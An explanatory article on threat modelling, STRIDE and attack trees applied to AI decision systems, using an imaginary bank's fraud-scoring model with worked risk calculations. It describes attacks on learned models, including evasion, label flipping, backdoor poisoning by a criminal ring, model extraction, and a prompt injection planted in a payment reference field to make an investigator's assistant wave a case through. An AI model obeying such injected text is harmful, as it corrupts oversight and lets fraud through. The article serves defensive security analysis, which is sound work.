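# Threat modelling and attack trees for AI-based decision systems

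## The decision system and the vocabulary of threat modelling

Threat modelling means examining a description of a system, usually a drawing, to find out how someone could attack it and what to do about it. Engineers have practised it on ordinary software since the 1990s. It is used with two related methods, attack trees and cybersecurity risk assessment. An attack tree is a diagram that breaks an attacker's goal into the steps that would achieve it, and a risk assessment ranks possible attacks by how likely and how damaging they are. A learned model is a program whose rules come from data rather than from a programmer. Banks, hospitals and utilities now use learned models to block payments, read scans and balance electricity loads, and the people who secure those systems have to work out how well the older methods apply to them.

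An AI-based decision system includes the model and the data, software and people that turn its output into a decision. An attacker can influence the outcome through any of these parts.

### From data to decision

An imaginary bank uses a model to score every outgoing payment between 0 and 1, with higher scores for payments that look more like past fraud. A rule blocks any payment that scores 0.9 or above and lets the rest through. Once a month the bank trains a new model on recent payments, labelled using customers' fraud reports and the verdicts of its own investigators. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (Bitton, Maman and colleagues, 2021) draws on the platforms that Uber and Google run to list 15 parts of a typical system, most of which the bank would need.

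The decision system begins with its data sources, which are the bank's own payment records and information about customers' devices bought from an outside supplier. One program extracts what the model needs from the bank's large shared store, another checks it for anomalies that would cause the model to learn something false, and a third turns it into features, the numbers the model takes as input (for example, how many new payees this customer has paid since yesterday). Labelling then attaches the right answer, fraud or legitimate, to each past payment.

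In training, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters until its scores fit those labels. The bank then evaluates the model, first on past payments not used in training, then on a small portion of live ones, where it compares the new model with the one in service. It stores the better model as a file in a repository, with its version number and settings. Serving software loads the file and scores payments as they arrive.

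The 15 parts do not cover what happens to the score after the model produces it. At the bank, a rule acts on the score. In a hospital, a radiologist may instead read the model's finding and decide whether to overrule it. An attacker who can raise the threshold in the bank's rule from 0.9 to 0.95 gets more fraud through without touching the model.

Monitoring and retraining complete the cycle. They are needed because spending habits and criminals' methods change, so a model trained on last year's payments grows less accurate, which engineers call drift. Bitton and colleagues say this is why a production system needs constant measurement and frequent retraining on fresh data, while a research project can use one fixed dataset. Retraining also gives outsiders a continuing opportunity to influence the model. In *Threat Modeling for AI*, Intel researchers Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid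 (2025) point out that developers never edit a model's rules directly, but change what the algorithm derives them from. An attacker who can alter the training data at will has the same indirect power, which the researchers class as influence over the model and rank below outright control. They add that developers often buy datasets or ready-trained models and can see little or nothing of how the seller made them.

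### Four questions and a diagram

The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, by fifteen practitioners and academics, defines threat modelling as analysing representations of a system to bring out concerns about its security and privacy. It reduces the work to four questions, which Tufts University traces to a book by Adam Shostack, one of the fifteen. Modellers answer "What are we working on?" by describing the system, "What can go wrong?" by listing threats, "What are we going to do about it?" by choosing countermeasures, and "Did we do a good enough job?" by checking the first three answers.

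NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines an asset as any item of value to stakeholders, tangible or intangible, including data and software. The bank's assets include its customers' money, the table of labels, the model file and the records of how well the model performs. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues list performance records as assets because a report of where a model errs can guide anyone who wants to exploit the errors. Bitton and colleagues define a vulnerability as a characteristic that makes an asset prone to attack, and a threat as a potential violation of a security property such as integrity. A control is a measure that reduces the risk. Suppose the bank copies customers' fraud reports into its label table without checking them. The unchecked copying is a vulnerability, the threat is that someone files false reports to mislead the next model, and having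 an investigator review each report before training would be a control.

People use these terms more loosely than the definitions suggest. *Threat Modeling*, a guide by Hernan, Lambert and colleagues to the method as Microsoft practised it, acknowledges that people interpret even the word "threat" differently and advises against worrying about terminology.

They answer the first question with a data-flow diagram. Rectangles stand for outside parties, circles for processes (running programs), pairs of parallel lines for data stores, and arrows for data flows between them. Dotted lines mark trust boundaries, where data or requests arrive from a party with different privileges or reliability.

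The bank's diagram shows the customer, the investigator and the supplier of device data as rectangles. It shows a scoring service, a case-handling program and a training job as circles. The three stores are the payment history, the label table and the model repository. Fourteen arrows connect these elements along three routes.

- Payment: the customer sends a request to the scoring service. The service receives device data from the supplier, reads the customer's past payments from the payment history and the current model from the repository, returns an approval or a refusal to the customer, and writes the payment with its score into the history. That makes six arrows.
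- Fraud report: the customer sends a report to the case-handling program, which reads the payment from the history, shows it to an investigator, receives a verdict and writes a label into the table. Five arrows.
- Training: once a month the training job reads the history and the labels, then trains, evaluates and writes a new model to the repository. Three arrows.

One dotted line separates the bank from its customers, and another separates it from the supplier. A third separates the investigators from the case-handling program, because an investigator can change what the next model learns. A fourth separates the live payment system from the environment where the model team keeps the labels, the training job and the repository. Nine of the 14 arrows cross at least one of these lines.

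Hernan and colleagues give several rules for a sound diagram, two of which matter here. The first is that every data store needs a writer and a reader. A diagram of the payment route alone would break this rule, because the scoring service reads a model that no process in the diagram writes. Tracing the model back to its source adds the training job, then the label table, then the customer who files reports. The same customer therefore sends the payments that one model scores and supplies some of the labels used to train the next. The second rule is to draw whatever lies beyond a trust boundary only as an outside party. The customer's rectangle therefore does not show the phone or the bank's app, because an attacker need not use either.

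### Six kinds of threat

For the second question, many analysts use STRIDE, a list of six threat categories named for their initials. Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg set it out at Microsoft in 1999, in a memo called *The Threats To Our Products*. Microsoft had at first asked its engineers to brainstorm threats from a diagram. Its post *STRIDE chart* (2007) reports that the exercise went much better with some structure. Each STRIDE category is the violation of one property that a secure system should have. The last column applies each category to the imaginary bank.

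| Threat | Property it violates | At the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | A thief logs in as the customer |
| Tampering | Integrity | An insider alters entries in the label table |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | A customer makes a payment, then reports it as fraud and denies having made it |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | Someone copies the payment history |
| Denial of service | Availability | A flood of requests stalls the scoring service |
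| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | An analyst with permission only to read models finds a way to release one |

Hernan and colleagues check processes against all six categories, data flows and data stores against only tampering, information disclosure and denial of service, and outside parties against only spoofing and repudiation. For the bank's diagram, this gives 18 checks for processes, 9 for data stores, 42 for data flows and 6 for outside parties, or 75 in all. They would put the most effort into the exposed flows that cross a trust boundary, but would not ignore the others, because an assumption about what lies inside the boundary may be wrong.

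Some of the answers suggest a remedy. Microsoft's *Threat modeling framework*, a training page, pairs every category with a type of control, such as authentication against spoofing. No bank can afford every control at full strength, so answering the third of the four questions requires some measure of risk. NIST defines risk as typically a function of the harm an event would do and its likelihood. The simplest such function is the product of the two. If thieves get 40 payments of €250 past the model each month, the bank loses €120,000 a year. If a corrupted training run costs €1.2 million and happens once in ten years, the expected loss is also €120,000 a year. The bank can take the first figure from its own books, but the second depends on an estimate of how often training runs are corrupted.

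A flaw can also be more likely to cause harm through an attack than by accident. Hernan and colleagues observe that a flaw triggered by chance once in a billion uses may be harmless in ordinary operation, but an attacker can set up the exact conditions that trigger it.

They acknowledge, on the fourth question, that they know of no well-established way to measure the quality of a threat model. They also cannot show that parts which are each safe from a threat remain safe when combined.

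### Attacks on the model itself

A thief who steals an administrator's password and swaps the model file needs no knowledge of machine learning. Other attacks exploit how models learn from data. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) provides a standard US government vocabulary for these attacks. It sorts them by stage (training or deployment), by the attacker's goal, and by what the attacker can do and knows. Five of its terms recur in work on decision systems, and the banking examples below are illustrative.

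In an evasion attack, the attacker modifies an input to a deployed model so that the model gets it wrong, usually while keeping the input close to the original. In image recognition, the change is often too slight for people to notice. For a card thief, the constraint is instead that the altered payment must still deliver the money. The thief might split one large transfer into several smaller ones, with times and types of merchant that match the victim's habits, until each scores below 0.9.

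Poisoning takes place during training. The attacker inserts or modifies training data, or interferes with the training process itself. Vassilev and colleagues call the attack label flipping if the attacker can change only the labels, as a bribed investigator would by recording frauds as legitimate. A slower attack needs no insider. A criminal ring opens accounts and for some months sends harmless payments that share an unusual pattern, such as going late at night to new accounts at one small bank. Nobody reports them, so the monthly retraining trains the model to treat the pattern as a sign of legitimate payments. The ring then empties stolen accounts with payments that fit the pattern. This is backdoor poisoning, which a bank's customers can attempt because they have some control over both training data and later inputs. According to Vassilev and colleagues, it is the only class of attack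 in the literature that requires control over both.

In model extraction, the attacker works out details of the model, such as its parameters, often by sending it queries and studying the answers. The ring could push thousands of small payments through its own accounts, note which ones the bank blocks, and train a copy of the model on the results. It could then search for evasions on the copy without the bank seeing the attempts. The quality of the copy depends partly on what the model's answers reveal. Bitton and colleagues distinguish attackers who see only the decision from those who also see the score. A customer at this bank sees only the decision, while a partner firm that receives scores would see both.

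Membership inference reveals whether a particular record was in the training set. If a bank trains a model on all its customers, this reveals little more than that a person banks there. But if several banks train a joint model only on accounts that criminals have robbed, anyone who can establish that a neighbour's account was in the training set learns that the neighbour was a victim.

Prompt injection is an attack on language models, which receive instructions and the material to work on in the same stream of text. The model follows instructions hidden in untrusted text that has been added to a more trusted party's prompt. The injection is direct when the user types the instructions and indirect when an attacker plants them in something the model will read. The bank's scoring model reads numbers, so it is not vulnerable to this attack. But if the bank gives its investigators an assistant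 that summarises disputed payments, a fraudster can write in the payment's reference field that the customer has confirmed the transfer and the case needs no review. If the investigator accepts the summary, a false label enters the table, so the injection also causes poisoning.

Controls against these attacks have weaker theoretical support than cryptography does. Vassilev and colleagues note that widely used learning algorithms have no information-theoretic security proofs, and that engineers mostly adopt defences because they appear to work in practice.

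Specialists disagree about how to analyse an AI-based decision system. Some think ordinary threat modelling is enough, provided that the diagram includes the data. A second group wants assets and threat categories made for learned models, a third would have software generate and score the attack paths, and a fourth would start from failures and hazards, whether or not anyone intends them. They disagree about whether dependence on data defeats the analysis, whether anyone can trust the likelihoods, and which attacks have actually occurred and whether analysts find them.

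## How an attack tree is built and calculated

An attack tree starts from the attacker's goal, whereas STRIDE identifies threats one element at a time. If analysts can assign a number to each of the lowest steps in the tree, they can calculate one for the goal, compare the routes to it and estimate what a control would change.

### From fault trees to Schneier's article

Before attack trees, safety engineers drew similar diagrams called fault trees. A fault tree has an accident at the top, such as a reactor losing its cooling, and breaks it down into the component failures that would cause it. *Foundations of Attack Trees* (Mauw and Oostdijk, 2005) cites the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1981 handbook on fault trees as a sign that attack trees have a longer history than people usually acknowledge. Wideł, Audinot and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond 2014*, name the threat logic tree as another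 ancestor and think the arithmetic of attack trees certainly owes something to fault trees.

*Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999), published in the programmers' magazine *Dr. Dobb's Journal*, uses a safe as its main example. A thief can pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or arrange a faulty installation that makes it easy to open later. These are alternatives, so they sit under an OR. Learning the combination by eavesdropping requires both listening in and getting the owner to say it aloud, so these steps sit under an AND.

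Schneier first marks each of the lowest steps as possible or impossible, then gives each a price. On his invented prices, the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to the person who knows the combination. If the owner pays that person enough to raise the price of a bribe to $80,000, the cheapest attack becomes hiring thugs to threaten him, at $60,000. Defending against one attack can therefore raise the cost of the cheapest attack only to that of the next-cheapest. Which attacks are likely also depends on the attacker. Organised criminals will pay for expensive attacks and risk prison, while bored graduate students will usually not resort to bribery.

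To build a tree, he has analysts identify the attacker's possible goals and start a separate tree for each. They list every attack on the goal they can think of, then treat each attack as a goal in its own right and repeat. When they run out of ideas, they give the tree to someone else to extend, and may repeat this step for several months.

### Rules for passing values upwards

Schneier explained attack trees by example, and some researchers complained that their meaning was ambiguous. Mantel and Probst (2019) think this complaint is no longer justified, because several later papers, including Mauw and Oostdijk's, give exact definitions.

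For Mauw and Oostdijk, an attack tree is a finite set of nodes whose links run downwards and never form a loop. The top node, or root, is the attacker's overall goal. The bottom nodes, usually called leaves, are steps that the analyst does not break down further. Every node above the leaves has one or more "bundles" of nodes beneath it, and the attacker achieves it by achieving every node in any one bundle. This is equivalent to Schneier's AND and OR, which most later authors kept.

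Mauw and Oostdijk define the meaning of a tree as the list of attacks it contains, where an attack is a collection of leaves that together achieve the root. In their example of breaking into a building, the list has three attacks: steal the key and open the door, force the lock and open the door, and pick the lock and open the door. The list leaves out the nodes in between, since they only reflect how the analyst grouped the steps. Two analysts can therefore draw different trees that mean the same thing. Mauw and Oostdijk give two rewriting rules that flatten any tree into its list, and prove that two trees have the same list exactly when the rules can turn one into the other.

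To calculate with a tree, the analyst gives every leaf a value and picks one operation for OR nodes and another for AND nodes, depending on the question to be answered.

| Question | At an OR | At an AND |
|---|---|---|
| What does the cheapest attack cost? | Smallest value | Sum |
| How much skill does the easiest attack take? | Smallest value | Largest value |
| How much damage can one attack do? | Largest value | Sum |
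| How likely is the best single route to succeed? | Largest value | Product |
| How likely is at least one success if the attacker tries every route? | 1 minus the product of the chances of failure | Product |

The first four pairs satisfy Mauw and Oostdijk's condition that the order and grouping of values must not matter and that AND must distribute over OR. For cost, distribution means that *a* + min(*b*, *c*) always equals min(*a* + *b*, *a* + *c*). When the condition holds, working upwards from the leaves gives the same answer as listing every attack and comparing them. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga (2022) point out in *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* that the upward pass visits each node once, whereas listing the attacks can take a number of steps exponential in the number of nodes.

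Some sensible questions fail the condition, such as Mauw and Oostdijk's example of the cost of defending against every attack. Suppose that evading the bank's model required a stolen account and either of two ways of finding out the blocking threshold. Protecting accounts would cost the bank €20,000 a year, and closing off the two ways would cost €30,000 and €40,000. The bank can stop an AND by stopping its cheapest part, but it must stop everything under an OR. Working up the tree, the OR costs €70,000 to stop, and the AND above it costs the smaller of €70,000 and €20,000, which is €20,000. The written-out list has two attacks, and protecting accounts is the cheapest way to stop each, so adding them up gives €40,000 and counts the cost of protecting accounts twice. The result therefore depends on how the analyst drew the tree.

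The last row of the table also fails the condition, for a similar reason. Writing out the attacks repeats some leaves, and the formula would treat each copy as a separate chance of success. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues note that analysts can still calculate this probability from the leaves up if they subtract the overlap at every OR. The table's rule subtracts this overlap when the branches are independent.

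These rules don't account for the order of steps. Wideł and colleagues observe that even Schneier's own trees contain steps that can only happen in sequence, such as gaining access to a disk before reading a file on it. Later authors added a sequential AND for such cases. Order matters most when calculating time. If one step takes 30 days and another takes 2, the attack takes 30 days if the attacker can do both at once and 32 if they must be done in sequence.

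### A tree for the fraudulent payment

At the imaginary bank, the attacker's goal is to have a fraudulent payment approved. *Towards a Robust and Trustworthy Machine Learning System Development* (Xiong, Buffett and colleagues, 2021) lists known attacks by the stage of the learning process they target, including evasion at prediction and poisoning at retraining. Evasion and poisoning form two branches of the tree. The third branch, replacing the stored model, is an ordinary break-in. All the probabilities and costs below are invented.

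| Route | First step | Second step | Chance of success | Cost to attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Learn how the model reacts (0.5; €4,000) | Craft a payment that passes (0.4; €1,000) | 0.20 | €5,000 |
| Poisoning | Get false labels into the feedback data (0.3; €6,000) | Have the bank retrain on them unnoticed (0.2; €2,000) | 0.06 | €8,000 |
| Replacement | Gain write access to the model repository (0.05; €40,000) | Get the substitute past the release check (0.4; €10,000) | 0.02 | €50,000 |

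Each route is an AND, so its chance of success is the product of its two leaves' probabilities. For evasion this is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. The 0.4 has to be the chance of crafting a payment that passes once the thief knows how the model reacts. A thief without that knowledge would succeed less often, so using that thief's success rate would make the result too low.

The root is an OR, and its value depends on which routes the thief tries. A thief who tries only the best route succeeds with probability 0.20. If the thief tries all three, the attack fails only if every route fails. The probability of that is 0.80 × 0.94 × 0.98 = 0.737, so the attack succeeds with probability 0.263.

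The second figure assumes that the steps succeed or fail independently, and that the attacker tries each only once, attempts them all at the same time, and pays for each whether or not it works. *Cost-damage analysis of attack trees* (2023) sets out these assumptions in full. Criminals who attack banks do not stop after one try, and with five independent attempts at evasion, a thief's chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or 0.67. Attempting all three routes at once costs €63,000, but a thief who starts with evasion, tries poisoning only if evasion fails, and tries replacement only if both fail spends €49,000 on average for the same chance of success.

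If the bank limits the number of small test payments a new account can send, the chance of learning how the model reacts falls from 0.5 to 0.1, and the evasion route's chance of success falls to 0.04. A thief who tries every route then succeeds with probability 1 − 0.96 × 0.94 × 0.98 = 0.116, less than half the earlier 0.263. The best single route is now poisoning, at 0.06. Tightening the release check instead, so that a substitute model passes with probability 0.1 rather than 0.4, would only reduce the total from 0.263 to 0.252, because few attackers get as far as the check.

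The same tree also gives the minimum cost of an attack. Each AND node now adds the costs of its children, and the root takes the lowest cost among its branches. The cheapest attack is evasion, at €5,000. At the €250 per payment that thieves were taking in the previous section, an evasion that keeps working recovers its cost after 20 payments.

The bank might also want to see only the attacks that cost less than €10,000. It can strike out replacement as soon as it reaches the €40,000 leaf, because further steps never make an attack cheaper. Mauw and Oostdijk prove that trimming the tree like this is safe for conditions of this kind, but it can give wrong results for others. In their example, an attack has three steps that cost 5 each, two of them grouped under one node, and the condition keeps only nodes whose cost is not exactly 10. Trimming deletes the group, which costs 10, and leaves a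 one-step attack that would not work. The whole attack costs 15, so it should have been kept intact.

### Adding the defender

The limit on test payments changed a number in the calculation, but the tree doesn't show that the bank has such a limit or how a thief might get round it. To address this, *Attack–Defense Trees* (Kordy, Mauw and colleagues, 2012) adds nodes for the defender. Any node can have one countermeasure attached, which can be broken down into parts like any other goal and can itself be attacked.

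One example is a data centre that wants to keep its customers' data confidential. Passwords control access, but attackers can guess them using dictionaries, so the centre requires strong passwords. Staff then write these on notes or reuse them elsewhere, so an attacker can find the note or break into a weaker system where the same password works. A guard watches the building but carries keys to every room, which gives attackers a reason to bribe, overpower or rob the guard, so the centre adds cameras.

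Kordy and colleagues extend the upward calculation to trees that include countermeasures. To find the attacker's minimum cost, they give each of the defender's actions an infinite cost, because the attacker cannot carry it out. The cost of a step with a countermeasure is then its own cost plus that of the cheapest way to defeat the countermeasure. In the bank's tree, learning how the model reacts costs €4,000. If a thief can get round the limit on test payments by spending another €8,000 to spread them over more accounts, the step costs €12,000 and the whole evasion route costs €13,000. Poisoning, at €8,000, then becomes the cheapest attack. If there were no way round the limit, the cost of evasion would be infinite.

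Attack-defence trees suit measures that prevent an attack better than measures that detect it or limit the damage. In *Using attack-defense trees to analyze threats and countermeasures in an ATM*, Fraile, Ford and colleagues modelled a cash machine in a petrol station and came across several measures that detect attacks or limit damage. Thieves who ram the building and carry off the machine have succeeded in their attack, even if a tracking device later leads the police to them or an insurer pays for the loss. The team argued at length over where to put such measures in the tree, and suspected that the problem was the method, which does not clearly provide for them. A bank would have the same trouble placing refunds to victims and alarms that go off after the money has left.

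### When two branches share a leaf

So far every leaf has belonged to one branch. Suppose now that both evasion and poisoning depend on opening accounts under false names, and that a ring manages this with probability 0.5. Once it has the accounts, it is certain to learn how the model reacts, and it gets false labels into the feedback data with probability 0.6. The routes have the same probabilities as before, 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 for evasion and 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.06 for poisoning. But the total of 0.263 is no longer right, because it treats the two routes as independent, when both fail if the ring fails to open accounts.

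To correct this, calculate the tree separately for each outcome of the shared leaf, which is whether the ring has accounts. Without accounts, only replacement can work, with probability 0.02. With accounts, the ring succeeds at evasion with probability 0.4, at poisoning with probability 0.12 and at replacement with probability 0.02, so the probability that at least one works is 1 − 0.6 × 0.88 × 0.98 = 0.483. The two cases are equally likely, so the overall probability of success is their average, 0.251.

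The error here is small and overstates the risk, but it can be large and understate the risk when the shared leaf sits under an AND. Suppose a very large payment needs two approvals, and a thief can forge either one only with the same administrator's password, which the thief obtains with probability 0.05. The upward pass multiplies 0.05 by 0.05 and gives 0.0025. The correct probability is 0.05, twenty times as high. An analyst who draws the password as two separate leaves will conclude that the second approval adds protection when it adds none. Shared data can cause several safeguards to fail at once in the same way, which is one reason some specialists doubt that the analysis can handle dependence on data.

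Cost calculations can go wrong for the same reason. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues give a tree with three leaves that cost 3, 2 and 4. The attacker needs either the first or second leaf, and either the second or third. Working upwards gives 2 + 2 = 4, although the second leaf alone meets both requirements at a cost of 2. The calculation still gives the correct minimum cost and best route for the bank's tree, despite the shared accounts, because evasion and poisoning are alternatives and each counts the accounts once.

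A repeated leaf may be correct or a mistake, depending on what the analyst means by it. Kordy and colleagues give the example of three doors that open with the same key. Having three doors instead of one doesn't affect whether a burglar can get through, but it increases the time needed. In another of their examples, writing the same 5-unit step twice raises the attacker's cost from 18 to 23, which is correct only if the attacker must do the step twice. Mauw and Oostdijk count repetitions, and use a shared node to mean that the attacker performs that part of the attack more than once. They note that ignoring repetitions would add the requirement that combining a value with itself leaves it unchanged. Minimum skill meets this requirement because the largest of 3 and 3 is 3, but minimum cost does not because the sum of 3 and 3 is 6. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues prove that the simple upward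 pass remains correct for minimum skill no matter how many leaves the branches share.

For other questions, analysts can work through the cases, as the bank did above. One shared leaf means two cases, ten mean 1,024, and twenty mean more than a million. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues instead convert the tree into a binary decision diagram, a standard tool for checking computer hardware and software. The diagram takes the leaves in a fixed order and branches according to whether the attacker carries out each step. Where two branches lead to the same remaining problem, the diagram joins them, so the computer solves that problem only once.

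The calculation then takes time proportional to the size of the diagram, which in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of leaves. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues prove that finding the smallest successful attack in a tree with shared parts is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast on every large tree, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. In practice the diagrams are usually compact. If part of the tree shares nothing with the rest, analysts can also calculate it separately and replace it with a single value. The paper does not solve the case of trees that have both shared parts and steps in a fixed order.

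### What users find hard

People who build these trees usually worry more about missing an attack than about the arithmetic. Schneier conceded in 1999 that there is always a chance of forgetting one, and the calculation treats a forgotten attack as having a probability of zero. The payment tree, for example, has no branch for a fraudster who telephones customers and persuades them to send the money themselves, from their own phones and in normal-looking amounts. If that works with probability 0.3, the chance that at least one route succeeds rises from 0.263 to 0.484. No plausible correction to the leaves of the replacement route would change the result as much.

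To avoid missing attacks, Fraile and colleagues built their cash-machine tree on categories from published incident reports and compared its attacks with known ones. Data on past attacks was hard to get because businesses and governments want to protect their reputations and avoid helping imitators. The team's financial specialist pieced the evidence together from card-industry security guidelines, trade associations and police reports. A bank could check its tree in the same way against the list by Xiong and colleagues. The check would reveal attacks on raw data collection and feature extraction, for which the tree above has no branch, but not attacks that nobody has described yet.

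The number of attacks in a tree also grows quickly, because the options for each step multiply. If a thief can carry out the first step of a route in three ways and the second in four, seven leaves represent twelve attacks. In the cash-machine tree, the part where the thief connects a device to the machine's computer represents 900 attacks. Four specialists spent six days on the whole tree, and at least two of them checked every change. Wideł and colleagues call manual construction tedious and error-prone, and some researchers prefer to use software to generate attack graphs from facts about the system.

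Even a compact attack tree can be too large to use. Gadyatskaya, who worked on the cash-machine study, warned in a talk on industrial practice that people struggle to understand a big tree or make decisions from it. She also pointed out that people start from the goal and work down, while a tree's formal meaning is defined by combinations of leaves. A manager may therefore agree with every subgoal in the upper part of a tree without noticing that the steps in the leaves beneath one of them would not achieve it.

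The notation seems to be less of an obstacle. Earlier studies had tested it only on people with a strong background in computer science. Schiele and Gadyatskaya (2025) studied 102 participants to see how much that background mattered, and concluded in *A limited technical background is sufficient for attack-defense tree acceptability* that a limited one is enough for people to accept the method. A bank could reasonably ask its fraud investigators to help draw the tree, though their willingness to use the method doesn't show that the tree will be complete.

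Finally, someone has to keep the tree up to date. Schneier warned that the values change as attacks become easier and as analysts learn more, and Kordy and colleagues describe security as an endless arms race in which each defence prompts new attacks. They consider it very simple to add a new attack or defence to the tree, but re-estimating the leaves takes more work. At the bank, the 0.4 chance of crafting a payment that passes applies to one model, and the bank trains a new model every month. That figure may be out of date within a few weeks, while the chance of gaining write access to the repository may stay the same for years.

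## The view that ordinary threat modelling is enough if the diagram includes the data

The bank's data-flow diagram already shows its training data as stores, and the people and firms who supply that data as outside parties beyond a trust boundary. Some security practitioners conclude that AI-based decision systems need no new threat modelling method. On this view, an analyst who misses data poisoning has left the training data off the diagram and should add it.

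In *Threat Modeling AI Systems*, Novack describes practitioners who hold a blunt form of the view, "There's nothing new here", and treat AI security as traditional security for a new type of application. Microsoft's *Applying security fundamentals to AI* (2026) comes close to this when it advises heads of security that AI is software and raises the same basic concerns about leaks and access as any other software. Adam Shostack, a co-author of the Threat Modeling Manifesto, set out a more careful form of the view in 2020 in reply to earlier guidance from Microsoft.

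### Microsoft's guidance and Shostack's reply

Microsoft published two documents on the subject in November 2019. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien et al., 2019) lists 11 kinds of attack and 6 kinds of unintended failure. *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh et al., 2019) builds guidance for security reviews around that list.

Marshall and colleagues argue that engineers should view trust boundaries differently, and they tell reviewers to assume that an attacker has compromised both the training data and its provider. They called data poisoning the greatest security threat in machine learning at the time because there was no standard way to detect or counter it and developers depended on unvetted public data. In one of their examples, a company trains its models on oil-futures data from a well-known, trusted website. An attacker breaks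 into the website and changes the data, and the company gets no warning that the figures are false.

Much of the guidance consists of questions, several of which apply directly to the imaginary bank:

- Does the model learn from inputs that users supply? The bank's does, through fraud reports and through the payments themselves.
- If someone poisoned the data, how would you know? The bank would need to watch for sudden changes in the mix of payments and labels.
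- Could you trace a bad record to the point where it entered the dataset? The bank could do this only if each label carried the name of the customer and investigator behind it.
- Could you isolate the bad records and retrain, or return to an earlier model? The repository would have to keep old versions.

Shostack replied in January 2020 with *Threat Modeling Thursday*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog. He welcomed the guidance, but the heading about trust boundaries puzzled him. He read it as advice to consider where training data comes from and to notice the boundaries there. He could not see why that changed how he viewed boundaries, since he already tried to track all of them. The question about user-supplied inputs seemed to him another way of asking whether the team had drawn a diagram that included its training data.

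He also worried that a long list of review questions would leave threat modelling to a security adviser at the end of a project. He rephrased some of the questions for the design stage and added one about what the team will do to bring in each new data source. If the bank asked that question before signing with its device-data supplier, it could still insist that the supplier report break-ins.

Shostack is right about the lines on the diagram, since an analyst would draw one between the bank and its supplier for any purchased data. But assuming a compromise requires a further check. At a boundary, an engineer would normally check that the data came from the supplier and that nobody altered it on the way. In the oil-futures example, the data would pass both checks, so the company would also have to examine the figures themselves. Marshall and colleagues suggest comparing the distribution of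 the data from day to day.

Diagrams can also reveal that a check is missing. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Five Threat Model Diagrams for Machine Learning* includes a sketch of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that picked up racist material from Twitter users. Shostack doubts that his sketch accurately shows how Tay learned, but it clearly shows that no process checked the quality of the data. The bank's diagram shows an investigator reviewing fraud reports, but nobody reviewing the payments that customers don't report. The criminal ring's backdoor, described earlier, enters the training data through those unreviewed payments.

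### The X-ray and the clinical image store

Siva Kumar and colleagues list 11 attacks and state whether each violates the traditional notion of access or authorisation. They say that four do, including tampering with a model that others download and exploiting an ordinary software bug, and that seven do not, including poisoning, model extraction and perturbation (their name for evasion). If they are right, an analyst who looks only for unauthorised access will miss most of these attacks.

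Shostack disputed their first example, in which an attacker adds noise to an X-ray so that the model classifies a normal scan as abnormal. According to the description he quotes, the attack requires no special privileges. He sketched the system as he imagined it, with the scans in a clinical image store. An attacker might easily get a copy of a scan, and Shostack allows that someone might even post one on Instagram in DICOM, the format hospitals use. The attacker could then add noise to the copy, but would need special privileges to write it back into the clinical store for the model to classify.

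He added that the attacker has committed at least one traditional misuse, tampering. The hospital can therefore respond with ordinary controls, by restricting who may write to the store and logging every change. *Holistic Cyber Threat Modeling for Machine Learning-Based Systems* also addresses how the two kinds of attack fit together, in a healthcare case study that adapts STRIDE to cover conventional and adversarial attacks.

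This reply fails when the attacker is allowed to supply the input. Siva Kumar and colleagues also cite researchers who made sunglasses that cause a recognition system to misidentify faces. Anyone wearing them supplies the misleading image by looking at the camera. The same problem arises in the X-ray example if a clinic has permission to upload its own scans and earns more when the model finds something abnormal. The diagram would still show correctly who can write to the store, but that would include the attacker.

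Bank customers are in the same position as that clinic. A thief using a stolen account commits spoofing, and a stronger login might stop the thief before the model scores anything. But a customer who plans to make a payment, deny it and claim a refund can use their own account. They can choose an amount, time and payee that keep the score below 0.9 without breaking any access rule. Marshall and colleagues observed that many attacks begin with legitimate access to the interface through which users query a model.

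The diagram still helps, because it shows that the customer's request crosses a trust boundary and so shouldn't be trusted. But it doesn't show what to check. Ordinary input validation would confirm that the amount is a number and that the payee's account exists. A payment designed to evade detection passes both checks because it is valid.

### STRIDE applied to the payment system

An analyst can test the ordinary method on four parts of the bank's system: the training store (the payment history), the label feed, the model store and the scoring interface. The analyst checks each part, and the customers and investigators who supply the labels, against the threat categories that Hernan and colleagues assign to that kind of element. The table shows some of the results.

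| Part | Category | Threat | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training store | Tampering | An insider alters past payments before the monthly training run | Restrict write access and compare the records with fingerprints kept elsewhere |
| Training store | Denial of service | Someone deletes the history, so training stops | Keep backups |
| Label feed | Spoofing | A thief files reports in a customer's name | Require a second proof of identity |
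| Label feed | Tampering | A ring reports its own honest payments as fraud | Review reports and cap the labels that one account can contribute |
| Label feed | Repudiation | An investigator records a fraud as legitimate, then denies it | Log each verdict under a personal login |
| Model store | Tampering | An insider replaces the model file | Sign the file and check the signature before loading it |
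| Model store | Information disclosure | Someone copies the model and searches for evasions on the copy | Restrict read access |
| Scoring interface | Information disclosure | Thousands of small payments reveal how the model reacts | Limit test payments and return only the decision |
| Scoring interface | Denial of service | A flood of requests stalls the service | Limit requests from each source |
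| Scoring interface | Disputed | A customer shapes a payment to score below 0.9 | Train on known evasions and watch for repeated attempts |

An analyst with no background in machine learning could find most of these threats by working through the diagram. The ring's false reports are a slightly awkward fit for tampering, since the ring submits lies rather than altering data in transit. Embrace The Red's *Threat modeling a machine learning system*, a security blogger's worked example, also classifies this kind of attack as tampering.

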